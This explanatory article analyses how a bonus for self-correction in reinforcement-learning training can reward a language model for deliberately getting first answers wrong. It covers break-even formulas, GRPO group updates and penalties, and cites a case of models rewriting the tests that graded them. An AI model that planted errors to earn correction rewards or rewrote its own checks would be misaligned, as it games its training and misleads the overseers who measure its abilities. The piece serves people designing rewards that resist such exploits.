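# How rewarding a model for correcting its own errors can teach it to make them, and how designers try to prevent this

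## What a correction bonus is and why designers pay one

In research on language models, self-correction means that a model rechecks an answer it has just given and changes it if it finds a mistake. Models do this unreliably by default, so some developers train them to do it, partly with a correction bonus, which is extra reward for a second answer that improves on the first. But depending on the size of the bonus and how the training applies it, a model can earn more reward by getting the first answer wrong and then fixing it than by being right from the start.

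In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) gave each of two attempts at a question 1 point if it was correct and 0 if it was not. They added a bonus to the second attempt of α × (second score − first score), with α = 10. A model that is right both times earns 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 points, while a model that is wrong and then right earns 0 + 1 + 10 = 11. These totals are arithmetic on the formula, not a finding of the paper, and they omit a small penalty for drifting away from the original model. Training both attempts on the combined total could reward a wrong first attempt, but the DeepMind group trained each attempt on its own points only, so the bonus did not count towards the first.

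### Policies, verifiers and rewards

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system acts and receives a numerical score called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot gets positive rewards for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative ones for breaking it. Its learned way of acting is called its policy. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

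The reward usually comes from a verifier, a program that checks an answer and returns a score, in most cases 1 or 0. For a maths problem, the verifier compares the final answer with a reference answer. For a programming task, it runs the code against tests.

Roughly, in each training step the model produces several outputs for the same question, the verifier scores them, and the procedure raises the probability of outputs that beat the others and lowers the probability of the rest. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) re-ran the DeepMind recipe on two open models, drawing eight samples per question and comparing each with the other seven. If two of the eight are right, each right sample scores 1 against an average of 1/7 for the other seven, a margin of +6/7, and each wrong one scores 0 against 2/7, a margin of −2/7. The update pushes each sample's probability in the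 direction of its margin and depends only on the scores, regardless of the reasons for them.

When a model gets two attempts at a question, designers must also choose how much the second attempt's reward counts towards the first. A trajectory is the complete record of one question, from the first attempt onward. The return of an action is the total reward credited to it, including later rewards. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight of the next turn's reward in that total. The first attempt's return is only its own score when γ = 0, but also includes the second attempt's full reward, with any bonus, when γ = 1.

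### Two attempts, four outcomes

In the basic setup, the model answers a question, is told to review its answer, and then answers again. DeepMind's instruction for maths begins "There might be an error in the solution above", without indicating whether there is one. The verifier scores both attempts during training, but the model doesn't receive the verifier's verdict when it is in use. Researchers call this *intrinsic* self-correction, to distinguish it from correction with outside help, such as a failed test, a search result or a user's complaint.

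Each question ends in one of four ways. The table shows how often each occurred when Kumar and colleagues put the untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash through the two attempts on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and what each would earn in total under the formula above. (The shares for the two unchanged outcomes follow by subtraction from the published ones, and the totals are again arithmetic on the formula.)

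| First attempt | Second attempt | Share of questions | Total reward at α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 36.8% | 2 |
| wrong | right | 4.6% | 11 |
| right | wrong | 15.8% | −9 |
| wrong | wrong | 42.8% | 0 |

First-answer accuracy is the share of questions right on the first attempt, here 36.8 + 15.8 = 52.6%. Second-answer accuracy is 36.8 + 4.6 = 41.4%. The two middle rows are the flips, and papers report them in two different ways that are easy to confuse. Kumar and colleagues give flips as shares of all questions, as in the table. Others give them as conditional rates, which say more about the model's judgement: the keep rate k is the chance that the second attempt is right after a right first attempt, and the fix rate f is the chance that it is right after a wrong one. For Gemini 1.5 Flash the table implies k of about 70% and f of about 10%. Writing p for first-answer accuracy,

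second-answer accuracy = p × k + (1 − p) × f.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, calls these quantities the harm rate (1 − k) and the recovery rate (f), and points out that the better a model's first answers are, the more right answers a review can break and the fewer wrong ones it can fix. A review changes accuracy by (1 − p) × f − p × (1 − k). When p, the accuracy of the first answers, is 90%, a review raises accuracy only if the recovery rate is more than nine times the harm rate.

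### Why pay for correction at all

The clearest reason to reward correction is that the model's accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it was asked to check its work. It changed almost a third of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only a tenth of its wrong ones.

The obvious remedy, training the model on examples of good corrections, raised accuracy by at most 1.8 points between the first and second attempts when Kumar and colleagues tried two versions of it. Both versions used answers the model had produced itself. In the first, they fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on two-attempt records in which a wrong answer became right. Accuracy still fell from 55.4% on the first attempt to 41.2% on the second. Adding records in which both answers were right eliminated the drop and most of the changes, leaving a gain of 0.4 points. In the second version, they paired wrong answers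 with right ones sampled separately, which produced the 1.8-point gain. Adding right-right pairs reduced that gain to zero, with accuracy at 55.0% on both attempts and no answers changing from right to wrong or wrong to right.

This is behaviour collapse, in which the model gives its best first answer and then never changes it in substance. The accuracy figures show only whether answers changed between right and wrong, so the group also measured how much the text differed between the two attempts. The fine-tuned models often made no edits. In the paired version, fine-tuning also made the model better at correcting a fixed set of old first answers but worse at correcting its new ones, because its mistakes no longer matched those in the training examples.

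Reinforcement learning avoids that mismatch, because the model practises on its own current mistakes. It still did not prevent the collapse. Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, but accuracy rose on both attempts and the gap between them stayed the same. The model soon learned to leave its answer unchanged most of the time.

Their explanation is that two strategies earn the same reward on the training set. When the model initially gets a training question wrong, training can teach it to review its answer and correct it on the second attempt, or to get the first answer right and then copy it. The verifier returns 1 for the final answer in both cases, and a large model has enough capacity to reach near-perfect scores on the training questions either way. The strategies produce different results only on new questions, where reviewing still helps but copying repeats any error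 in the first attempt. Because the reward comes from the training questions, it doesn't favour reviewing over copying. If first attempts also earn points, correcting a wrong answer scores lower than being right from the start, since a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 point and two right answers earn 2.

The correction bonus breaks the tie. It leaves the rewards for right-right and wrong-wrong unchanged, raises the reward for wrong-right, and heavily penalises right-wrong. In the full DeepMind method, which has other parts, review raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points with the bonus and by 2.6 without it. That supports the designers' reasoning, but only weakly, because the difference is nine questions on a 500-question test.

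To get a model to practise correction, a designer has to make a wrong answer followed by a right one attractive relative to two right answers. This causes trouble because the model controls which of the two sequences it produces.

### How well current models review their own answers

Gemini 1.5 Flash is a 2024 model, and its collapse under review isn't typical of today's systems. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and found that unaided review mostly helped. On logic puzzles that ask for true/false values satisfying a formula, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. On the open-ended part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained 1.4 points, and review changed a right answer to a wrong one on only 0.4% of the questions.

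However, Stav and colleagues chose tasks where they had reason to expect review to work, such as puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. A small net gain can also hide many new errors. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, review raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 34.2% to 35.4%. The model corrected wrong answers on 10.6% of all questions but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 9.3%, so it abandoned more than a quarter of the answers it had first gotten right.

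Zhang's survey of 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) had less encouraging results. Review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Zhang also compared five wordings of the review instruction across 11 models on the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least.

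Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, and they do much of their reviewing inside that chain. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) studied four such models and found that over 90% of revisions did not change whether the answer was correct. That resembles behaviour collapse, though a long chain naturally contains many checks of answers that were already right.

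Some evidence suggests that models can correct their own errors but often don't. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models treat an error in their own output with how they treat the same error when it appears as someone else's. Most models miss more of their own, a gap that Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot and puts at 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Across fourteen open models the average is 64.5%, and appending the word "Wait" to the output cuts it by 89.3%, according to the summary of Tsui's results in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). If adding one word can elicit self-correction, a reward should be able to as well. But in *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) the correct answer after a mistake and had them write themselves a hint. The hints raised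 accuracy by only 4.4% on average, which suggests that these models often could not tell what had gone wrong.

These results don't cover the strongest models released since, and the need for a bonus may well shrink as models improve. But in the published results, models still only inconsistently tell right answers from wrong ones without help, which is the skill designers hope the bonus will teach.

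### Reward hacking and planted mistakes

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, defines it as "pursuing the measured score without doing the intended engineering work". Dharna and colleagues give the example of their household robot, which may hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets if it is rewarded for reducing *visible* clutter.

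An older example, from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, is closer to the problem with correction bonuses. A cleaning agent scored on the amount of dirt it picks up can raise its score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and picking it up again. Each pick-up is real cleaning, but the agent is rewarded for removing a mess it made.

In a language model, a planted mistake is a first-attempt error on a question the model can answer, made more often because a later correction is rewarded. The term doesn't imply conscious intent. Training may have made certain wrong first answers more likely because high total rewards tended to follow them. Abbasloo and Cheng, who also reward corrections, call the exploit obvious and describe it as a policy that would "degrade the first answer so that there is always something to correct".

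Deliberate mistakes also inflate the usual measure of success, which is the gain in accuracy from the first attempt to the second. Suppose a model scores 60% on its first attempts and 64% on its second, a gain of 4 points. If it then starts deliberately getting another 10% of the questions wrong on the first attempt and corrects them all on the second, it scores 50% and then 64%. The gain rises to 14 points, but the final answers are no better.

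## When a deliberate mistake pays

Whether a deliberate mistake earns more reward than a right answer depends on the size of the bonus, the discount factor, and how often the model keeps right answers and fixes wrong ones. A short calculation from these values gives the break-even condition.

### The break-even condition

Write r1 and r2 for the scores of the two attempts, each 1 or 0. With the second attempt's score and bonus weighted by γ, the return of the first attempt is

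r1 + γ[r2 + α(r2 − r1)].

Suppose the first attempt is right. It earns 1 point immediately. With probability k the second attempt is also right, which adds γ, because the two scores are equal and the bonus is zero. With probability 1 − k the model breaks its answer, and the second attempt scores 0 with a bonus of −α. On average, a right first attempt returns

1 + γ[k − α(1 − k)] = 1 + γ[(1 + α)k − α].

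Now suppose the first attempt is wrong. It earns nothing immediately. With probability f the model fixes the answer and earns 1 + α on the second attempt, and otherwise it earns nothing at all. On average, a wrong first attempt returns

γ(1 + α)f.

An error pays when γ(1 + α)f is larger than 1 + γ[(1 + α)k − α]. Moving the terms around gives

γα > 1 + γ(1 + α)(k − f).

The condition is easier to read if the return is regrouped by attempt:

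return = (1 − γα) × r1 + γ(1 + α) × r2.

A right first answer earns 1 point but lowers the bonus by γα, because it leaves nothing to improve. When γα is above 1, being right the first time directly lowers the return. It then helps only by making a right second answer, which is worth γ(1 + α), more likely by k − f. A deliberate error raises the expected return when the direct loss from being right, γα − 1, is larger than this indirect gain, γ(1 + α)(k − f). Kumar and colleagues used γ = 0 in their main runs. At that setting, the bonus and the second answer don't affect the return from the first answer, so no bonus can make an error worthwhile.

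### Working through a bonus of 10

The table gives the return of the first attempt for each of the four outcomes, in general and for two sizes of bonus.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Any α and γ | α = 1, γ = 1 | α = 10, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1 + γ | 2 | 2 |
| wrong | right | γ(1 + α) | 2 | 11 |
| right | wrong | 1 − γα | 0 | −9 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With α = 10 and γ = 1, the condition becomes 10 > 1 + 11(k − f), so a deliberate error earns more reward whenever k − f is below 9/11, or about 0.82. If a model keeps 95% of its right answers (k = 0.95), a right first attempt earns 1 + 11 × 0.95 − 10 = 1.45 on average. A wrong first attempt earns 11 × 0.30 = 3.30 on average if the model fixes 30% of its wrong answers (f = 0.30), but only 1.10 if it fixes 10%. For this model, the error earns more reward when the fix rate is above about 13%.

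The rate is this low because, compared with two right answers, a mistake that the model then fixes gains 9 points and one that it fails to fix loses only 2. Even a model that never changes a right answer to a wrong one would score higher on average by making deliberate mistakes if it fixed more than two in eleven.

We can repeat this calculation for real models using the flip rates that Kumar and colleagues published. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH and Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, before and after training them. The returns below, calculated from those rates, are what the first attempt would have earned at α = 10 if γ had been 1. The last column shows the bonus above which a wrong first attempt would earn more than a correct one.

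| Model and test | k | f | Right first attempt | Wrong first attempt | Error pays if α is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash on MATH, before | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1.30 | 1.07 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 Flash on MATH, after | 0.98 | 0.15 | 1.74 | 1.60 | 10.9 |
| 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, before | 0.91 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.88 | 6.6 |
| 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, after | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.37 | 3.51 | 4.3 |

In three of the four cases, a wrong first attempt returns more reward. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash would get more reward by starting with a wrong answer, even though it fixes few errors, because each right answer it changes to a wrong one returns −9. After training, a right first attempt returns slightly more, but three more corrections among the model's 200 wrong answers would reverse that.

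Training moved the break-even bonus in opposite directions on the two tests. On MATH, the main change was that the model stopped changing right answers to wrong ones, and the break-even bonus rose from 4.0 to 10.9. On HumanEval, the main change was that it corrected more wrong answers, and the break-even bonus fell from 6.6 to 4.3. So a bonus that is safe at the start of training can become unsafe because the model has learned to correct itself.

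### How large a bonus is safe

Solving the condition for α gives the break-even bonus:

α = [1 + γ(k − f)] / [γ(1 − (k − f))].

When k and f are equal, this threshold is 1/γ. It rises as k − f increases, and grows without limit as k − f approaches 1, the value for a model that never changes whether its answer is right. Any bonus of at most 1/γ is therefore safe for a model that keeps right answers at least as reliably as it fixes wrong ones.

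At γ = 1 the safe limit is α = 1, where the first score cancels out of the return and leaves 2 × r2. Right-right and wrong-right both earn 2, as the table of outcomes shows. This removes the incentive to start wrong, along with any direct reward for starting right.

That leaves designers a narrow range for α, which Kumar and colleagues describe as "ideally larger than 1.0". They also tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1.0, which is under the safe limit of 1.25, and got behaviour collapse, just as they had without a bonus. The returns are at least consistent with this, since two right answers earn 1.8 and a corrected mistake earns only 1.6. But one setting doesn't show that every safe bonus is too weak to work.

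The opposite extreme is to reward only the improvement, r2 − r1. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, warn that a model trained this way may deliberately give a worse first answer to increase the difference. A right first attempt returns k − 1, which is at most zero, while a wrong one returns f, which is at least zero. A wrong first attempt therefore earns a higher reward unless the model keeps every right answer (k = 1) and fixes no wrong ones (f = 0).

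### A flat payment for a corrected answer

Some designers pay a fixed amount b for a wrong answer followed by a right one and don't penalise the reverse. Suppose that the training credits both attempts with one total, made up of the second score, the first score multiplied by a weight w, and b if the model has corrected itself. A right first attempt then returns w + k on average and a wrong one returns (1 + b)f. An error pays when

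(1 + b)f > w + k.

The threshold for b depends heavily on w. With k = 0.95 and f = 0.90, a deliberate error raises the expected reward once b exceeds about 1.17 if the first answer has full weight (w = 1), but once b exceeds about 0.06 if only the final answer counts (w = 0). If the model always keeps correct answers and fixes wrong ones, the condition at w = 0 becomes 1 + b > 1. Any positive b is then enough, even 0.01, because the planted mistake doesn't reduce the rest of the reward.

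There is a safe limit here too. If k is at least f, a reward no larger than w can't make a deliberate error worthwhile, because f is at most k and bf is at most w, so (1 + b)f is at most k + w.

Abbasloo and Cheng use a reward that is exactly at this limit in one case. Their model answers a question, writes an argument against its own answer, judges that argument and then gives a final answer. A right first answer earns 1 point, a right judgement earns 0.4, and a right final answer earns 1, or 2 if both the first answer and the opposing one were wrong. Under this formula, a model that is right throughout earns 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4. A model that gets the first two answers wrong but the judgement and final answer right also earns 0.4 + 2 = 2.4, because the extra point for recovering offsets the point lost on the first answer.

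A flat payment is slightly safer than a multiplied difference of the same size. With b = 10, w = 1 and k = 0.95, a right first attempt returns 1.95 under the flat payment and 1.45 under the multiplied difference with α = 10, and the break-even fix rate is 18% instead of 13%. The multiplied difference returns less because it heavily penalizes turning a right answer into a wrong one. Designers include this penalty to discourage careless changes, but a model can only incur it by being right first. For a model that keeps 70% of its right answers, a right first attempt returns 1.70 under the flat payment and −1.30 under the multiplied difference.

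A two-attempt format also lets the model earn the correction reward only once per question. This prevents repeated cycles of breaking and fixing an answer, but the model can still plant a single mistake and correct it. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, about rewards for reaching milestones in game-like tasks, that giving a bonus only once stops an agent from accumulating it, but the bonus can still change which course of action the agent prefers.

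### Graded scores and tiny losses of quality

Many tasks have answers that can be partly right. Cho and colleagues score a program by the share of tests it passes. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to write code that reproduces a picture of a chart. The model sees the image its code produced, or the error message if the code crashed, and then revises the code. One of their scores averages four measures, each between 0 and 1, of how closely the result matches the original chart in type, layout, text and colour. In some runs they added a flat bonus whenever the revised code scored higher than the first version, by any amount.

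This bonus is much easier to exploit than one for a corrected answer, because the model doesn't need to fail first. Suppose it can reach a score of s on both attempts. Doing so earns s + ws. If it instead lowers its first score by a small amount δ and then restores it, it earns s + w(s − δ) + b. The difference is

b − wδ,

so the loss of quality pays whenever δ is less than b/w. One of Tang and colleagues' settings was b = 0.1 and w = 0.5, for which any loss under 0.2 pays. Leaving out one of ten text labels in a chart would lower the score by roughly 0.013. That costs less than 0.007 points in first-answer reward and earns a bonus of 0.1.

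Giving the first answer more weight lowers the ceiling on δ but never removes the incentive, because a small enough loss always subtracts less from the reward than the bonus adds. At w = 0 there is no ceiling, so the reward doesn't distinguish between a slightly worse first draft and a useless one. The useless draft has a practical advantage, though, because the second draft is almost certain to beat it.

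Requiring a minimum improvement for the bonus would help only if the minimum were large. When Tang and colleagues selected examples of good corrections for an earlier stage of training, they required a gain of at least 0.02, which they found was visible in the chart. With the same threshold for the bonus, a model could make its first draft 0.02 worse, which would lower its reward by 0.01 when w = 0.5, and still receive the 0.1 bonus. Removing the incentive would require a threshold of b/w = 0.2, which most honest improvements would not reach.

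The multiplied difference α(r2 − r1) doesn't have this weakness. If the second score stays the same, lowering the first by δ changes the return by (γα − 1)δ, so there is nothing to gain when α is at or below 1/γ. Above that limit, the gain is proportional to δ. A small drop in the first score raises the return only slightly, but the largest drop raises it the most.

A model may not learn to make deliberate mistakes even when the reward favours them. In Tang and colleagues' run with b = 0.1 and w = 0.5, the model mostly repeated its first draft and did not learn to plant small flaws.

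### Planted mistakes are easier to fix than honest ones

The fix rates in the examples from Kumar and colleagues come from honest errors, where the model has just tried and failed to answer the question and must find something it missed. A planted mistake is by definition on a question the model can answer. To fix it, the model can work out the answer again or complete a solution it had almost finished, so the relevant value of f is closer to the chance that it answers the question correctly when it tries.

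Abbasloo and Cheng's results indirectly suggest how big the difference could be. They asked two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, 327 questions, showed each model a challenger's answer and reasoning after its first answer, and recorded its final answer. When the model and the challenger were both wrong, the model rarely ended up right (3.5% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 10.1% for Gemma-2 9B). When the model was wrong and the challenger was right, the model usually adopted the right answer (84.1% and 93.2%).

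A model that plants a mistake is more like one with the right answer available, but the comparison is loose because the planting model has to supply that answer itself, while the challenger's is written out in the conversation. Both tested models also gave in too readily. When they were right and the challenger was wrong, they kept their answer only 53.3% and 25.1% of the time. Some of their success at accepting corrections was therefore deference, so the figures support the direction of the difference more than its size.

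The size matters less than it might seem, because the fix rate f changes so much. With α = 10 and γ = 1 again, a right first attempt returns 1.45. At a fix rate of 3.5%, a wrong first attempt returns 0.39, so the bonus looks safe. At 84.1%, a wrong first attempt returns 9.25, more than the right one.

Fix rates also vary with the kind of error. Cho and colleagues describe a program for detecting duplicates in a list. Its logic was correct, but it failed every test because the model had named the function *contains_duplicate* and the tests called *test_duplicate*. On the second attempt the model changed the name and the program passed. Nothing suggests that the model planted this mistake, but an error like this can lose the entire score and still take almost no work to fix.

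Crashes are similar, at least when the model sees the error message. Before building their own system, Tang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on the chart task. Its code ran for 74.8% of charts on the first draft and 85.5% on the second. Where both drafts ran, the second scored about one point lower out of 100, so revision helped by repairing crashes rather than by improving working code. Since training makes high-return outputs more frequent, it should favour whichever errors the model fixes most reliably. The relevant f is therefore the fix rate for the easiest errors, which is higher than the average over honest errors.

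If the model fixes planted mistakes as reliably as it keeps right answers, k − f is zero, and a deliberate mistake increases the model's reward when γα > 1. The break-even value of α is then equal to the limit of 1/γ, which looked cautious next to break-even values of 4 to 11.

Even that limit assumes that k is at least f, which may not hold. Telling the model that there might be an error encourages it to change its answer, which makes a right answer wrong but may fix a planted mistake. If the model fixes every planted mistake and keeps 95% of its right answers, the break-even bonus at γ = 1 is about 0.90. If it instead behaves like Gemma-2 9B, which under challenge kept 25.1% of its right answers and corrected 93.2% of its wrong ones, the break-even bonus is only about 0.19. For a margin of safety, a designer should assume that f is close to 1 rather than rely on the fix rate measured before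 training.

### Costs that push the other way

The condition already accounts for the risk of a failed fix through f. Any other losses from planting a mistake add to the right-hand side of the original comparison, so the mistake is worthwhile only if its extra return is larger than those losses.

Length is the most obvious drawback of a planted mistake, which can require a full rewrite where a right answer would need only a short confirmation. If the model can choose to stop after one attempt, the mistake adds a whole attempt. But in the two-attempt format the second attempt happens either way, and the reward formulas of Kumar, Cho and Tang and their colleagues include no penalty for length. Such a penalty would have to be very large to offset a large bonus. With α = 10, γ = 1, k = 0.95 and f = 0.90, a planted mistake has an expected reward of 9.90, compared with 1.45 for a right first answer,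 so the penalty would have to exceed 8 points in a system where a right answer earns 1. Small penalties matter more close to the safe limit. With α = 1.2, γ = 1 and equal keep and fix rates, the mistake gains only 0.2 points.

Most of these training methods also include a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before training. Suppose the reference model gets a question wrong 10% of the time, and training raises this to 100% without changing the relative frequencies of the wrong answers. The KL divergence is then ln(1/0.10), or about 2.3. Kumar and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.01 in the stage that included the bonus, so this shift would lower the reward by 0.023 points. In the example with a fix rate of 30%, the deliberate mistake raises the reward by 3.30 − 1.45 = 1.85 points, far more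 than the penalty takes away.

A question that the reference model almost always gets right is hardly better protected against deliberate mistakes, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of how rare the mistake was. If the reference model errs once in a thousand tries, the divergence is 6.9 and the penalty is about 0.07.

A heavier penalty would limit deliberate mistakes but not stop them. The policy that best balances reward and penalty multiplies the original odds of a wrong first answer by e^(gain/weight), where gain is the extra return from an error and weight is the strength of the penalty. At a weight of 1, which is a hundred times the weight above, a gain of 1.85 multiplies the odds by about 6.4, raising the share of wrong first answers from 10% to 41%.

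Strong penalties can also damage training. In a first stage without the bonus, Kumar and colleagues added a penalty on the first attempt, with a weight of 0.1 for maths and 0.25 for code. When Cho and colleagues tried this kind of penalty on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the divergence grew uncontrollably and the reward fell to zero. They suspect that the small model's two attempts were too similar for the penalty to restrict one without restricting the other. In 93% of the cases where its second answer was wrong, the model had barely changed the text.

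## How training turns the incentive into mistakes

A model can learn to make mistakes during training without planning them or knowing the reward formula. By chance, some of its samples start with a wrong answer and end with a right one. If those samples earn the highest returns, training raises the probability of every part of them that it credits with the return, which can include the wrong first answer. Dharna and colleagues point out that reward hacking often means optimising an objective exactly as its designers specified it. They separate flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment, such as a bug that lets an agent skip a task. Mistakes learned this way come from the reward, so a better verifier wouldn't prevent them, because the verifier already scores both answers correctly.

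### One group of four samples

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), draws several samples for the same question and scores each against the group's average. Suppose the group has four samples, α is 10, and training uses whole-trajectory credit, so both attempts in a sample receive the same total return. One sample is right twice, one corrects a mistake, and two are wrong twice. The average return is 13/4 = 3.25.

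| Sample | Return | Margin over the average | Effect on the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, then right | 2 | −1.25 | less likely |
| wrong, then right | 11 | +7.75 | more likely |
| wrong, then wrong | 0 | −3.25 | less likely |
| wrong, then wrong | 0 | −3.25 | less likely |

The only correct first answer in the group becomes less likely, because 2 points is below average in a group where one sample earned 11. The update also lowers the probability of the two mistakes that the model failed to fix, so it favours only mistakes that the model can fix.

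A single group may not show the overall direction of training. If the second sample had also failed, the returns would have been 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the correct first answer would have scored +1.5. Over many groups, the direction depends on the average returns, as in the break-even condition. For example, a model might never change a right answer, and a group might contain one right and three wrong first attempts. In such groups, the right attempt's margin averages −0.975 if the model fixes 30% of its wrong answers and +0.675 if it fixes 10%. Even at 10%, about a quarter of these groups make the right answer less likely.

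GRPO then divides each margin by the standard deviation of the group's returns. In a group where three samples are right twice and one corrects a mistake, the three score −0.58 each and the corrected mistake scores +1.73, whether α is 10 or 1.01, because the division removes the size of the gap between the returns. If the correction fails, the signs reverse. In groups like this, any bonus above the safe limit makes a mistake more likely over time once the model fixes it more than half the time. This gives some protection while the model's errors are genuine and hard to fix. But the model should nearly always be able to fix planted mistakes, so a bonus just above the limit encourages them as strongly as a huge one.

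Cho and colleagues omit this division. They compare each sample's reward with the average of the others and don't rescale the difference, so the size of the bonus keeps its full effect.

### Crediting each attempt with its own reward

Now suppose the same four samples receive per-attempt credit. The first attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, averaging 0.25. The correct first answer gets a margin of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, so training makes the correct answer more likely. The 11 points for the correction count only towards the second attempt.

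The second attempts earn 1, 11, 0 and 0, an average of 3, so the model gets a margin of −2 for keeping its right answer. If it had changed that answer to a wrong one, it would have earned −10, with a margin of −10.25. Training discourages keeping the right answer, but it discourages changing it much more strongly, so keeping it still becomes more likely relative to changing it.

Abbasloo and Cheng re-ran the DeepMind recipe with per-turn rewards and α = 10. Averaged over nine benchmarks, first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% on Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 32.9% on Gemma-2 9B. Training Gemma on single answers alone raised it to 37.0%, so the recipe produced less accurate first answers than single-answer training did. This gap isn't good evidence of planted mistakes, because the recipe rewards only the second attempt and holds the first close to the original model for half of the training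 steps, and because results varied a lot between the three Gemma runs.

Whole-trajectory credit is still common. Cho and colleagues multiply the update for both attempts by one trajectory reward, and Abbasloo and Cheng do the same for the first and final answers in their own method. Letting later rewards count towards earlier turns makes sense because a poor draft can be a useful step towards a good one.

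Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Kevin*, where they trained a model to write fast programs for graphics processors over several turns. A correct program scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a baseline, and an incorrect one scores 0. They considered giving each turn only its own score, but this did not reward early drafts that led to fast programs later. Giving every turn the best score in the trajectory ignored what each turn contributed. They settled on a discounted sum with γ = 0.4, so a turn's reward is its own score, plus 0.4 times the next one, 0.16 times the one after that, and so on.

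In their comparison of reward formulas, the chosen rule gave the best results over eight turns but lower correctness and speed on the first turn. Training for later turns can weaken the first one in this way without teaching the model to make deliberate errors. Their reward has no correction bonus, so failing first loses points. By their formula, two correct programs at baseline speed earn the first turn 1.3 + 0.4 × 1.3 = 1.82 points, while an incorrect program followed by a correct one earns it 0.52. A broken first draft would have to raise the next score by 3.25 points to make up the difference. Adding a large correction bonus would change this, because the first turn would receive a share of the bonus along with the credit for helping later turns.

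### What decides whether training finds the exploit

An incentive has no effect until the model produces samples that earn the reward. When Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, its answers to 4.6% of questions went from wrong to right by chance. When Cho and colleagues prompted a 1.5-billion-parameter model to correct its code, the figure was 1.4%. Baronio and colleagues use 128 trajectories per training step (16 for each of 8 tasks). With that many trajectories, the first rate would produce about six corrections per step and the second about two, so even a weak model would supply some examples almost immediately.

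However, most of those corrections would follow genuine errors on hard questions. If every other sample in the group gets both answers wrong, the designer wants the correction to be rewarded. The harm comes from groups that also contain right first answers, because only in those groups does the update favour a wrong first answer over a right one. Many designers choose training questions in a way that makes such groups common. Abbasloo and Cheng, for example, use a question only if the original model's success rate on it falls within a set band, which excludes questions the model nearly always or almost never gets right.

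In one of their runs, the reward favoured mistakes, but the model apparently didn't learn to make them. For this variant of their method, they halved the reward for a right first answer to 0.5 points and added 0.3 for a correction the model made itself. Recovering from two wrong answers then earned 2.7 points, compared with 1.9 for being right throughout. Yet first-answer accuracy was 70.6%, one fewer correct answer out of 327 questions than with the main version of the method.

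The most likely explanation is that the rewarded sequence was too rare. When the original Qwen3-8B and its challenger were both wrong, the model recovered only 3.5% of the time, and these recoveries made up about 0.5% of all exchanges. A planted mistake would also have earned the model less than being right throughout, unless the opposing argument, which the same model writes, missed the right answer. This is a single training run, so it can't show that the formula is safe.

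An exploit that fails early in training can also come back. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two models trained on programming tasks could rewrite the tests that graded them. In many samples, the models tried this from the first step, but their own programs still failed most of the rewritten tests. Since the attempts earned little reward, the models moved towards writing correct solutions. When that didn't earn enough either, they went back to rewriting tests, using a different strategy. Planted mistakes could follow a similar path. A model that rarely fixes its errors gains little from making more of them, but the bonus trains it to fix them, so the same mistakes may earn reward later in the run.

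Variety among samples matters because GRPO compares answers only within a group. If a model gets a question right 95% of the time, about a third of groups of eight will contain a wrong first answer. If it gets the question right 99.9% of the time, fewer than 1% of groups will. Planted mistakes are therefore likely to start on moderately difficult questions, although they could spread to easier ones because the same network answers both. Training usually samples answers fairly randomly to keep them varied. Baronio and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0.9, and Abbasloo and Cheng set it to 1.0.

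GRPO also limits how quickly a rare answer can spread. It stops raising the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) once that probability has risen by a set proportion since sampling, 28% in Baronio and colleagues' setup. If the first answer depends on one token whose probability grows by 28% per batch, it takes about 16 batches to rise from 1% to 50%. Their main run lasted 40 steps, so a limit of this kind would delay the exploit but not prevent it.

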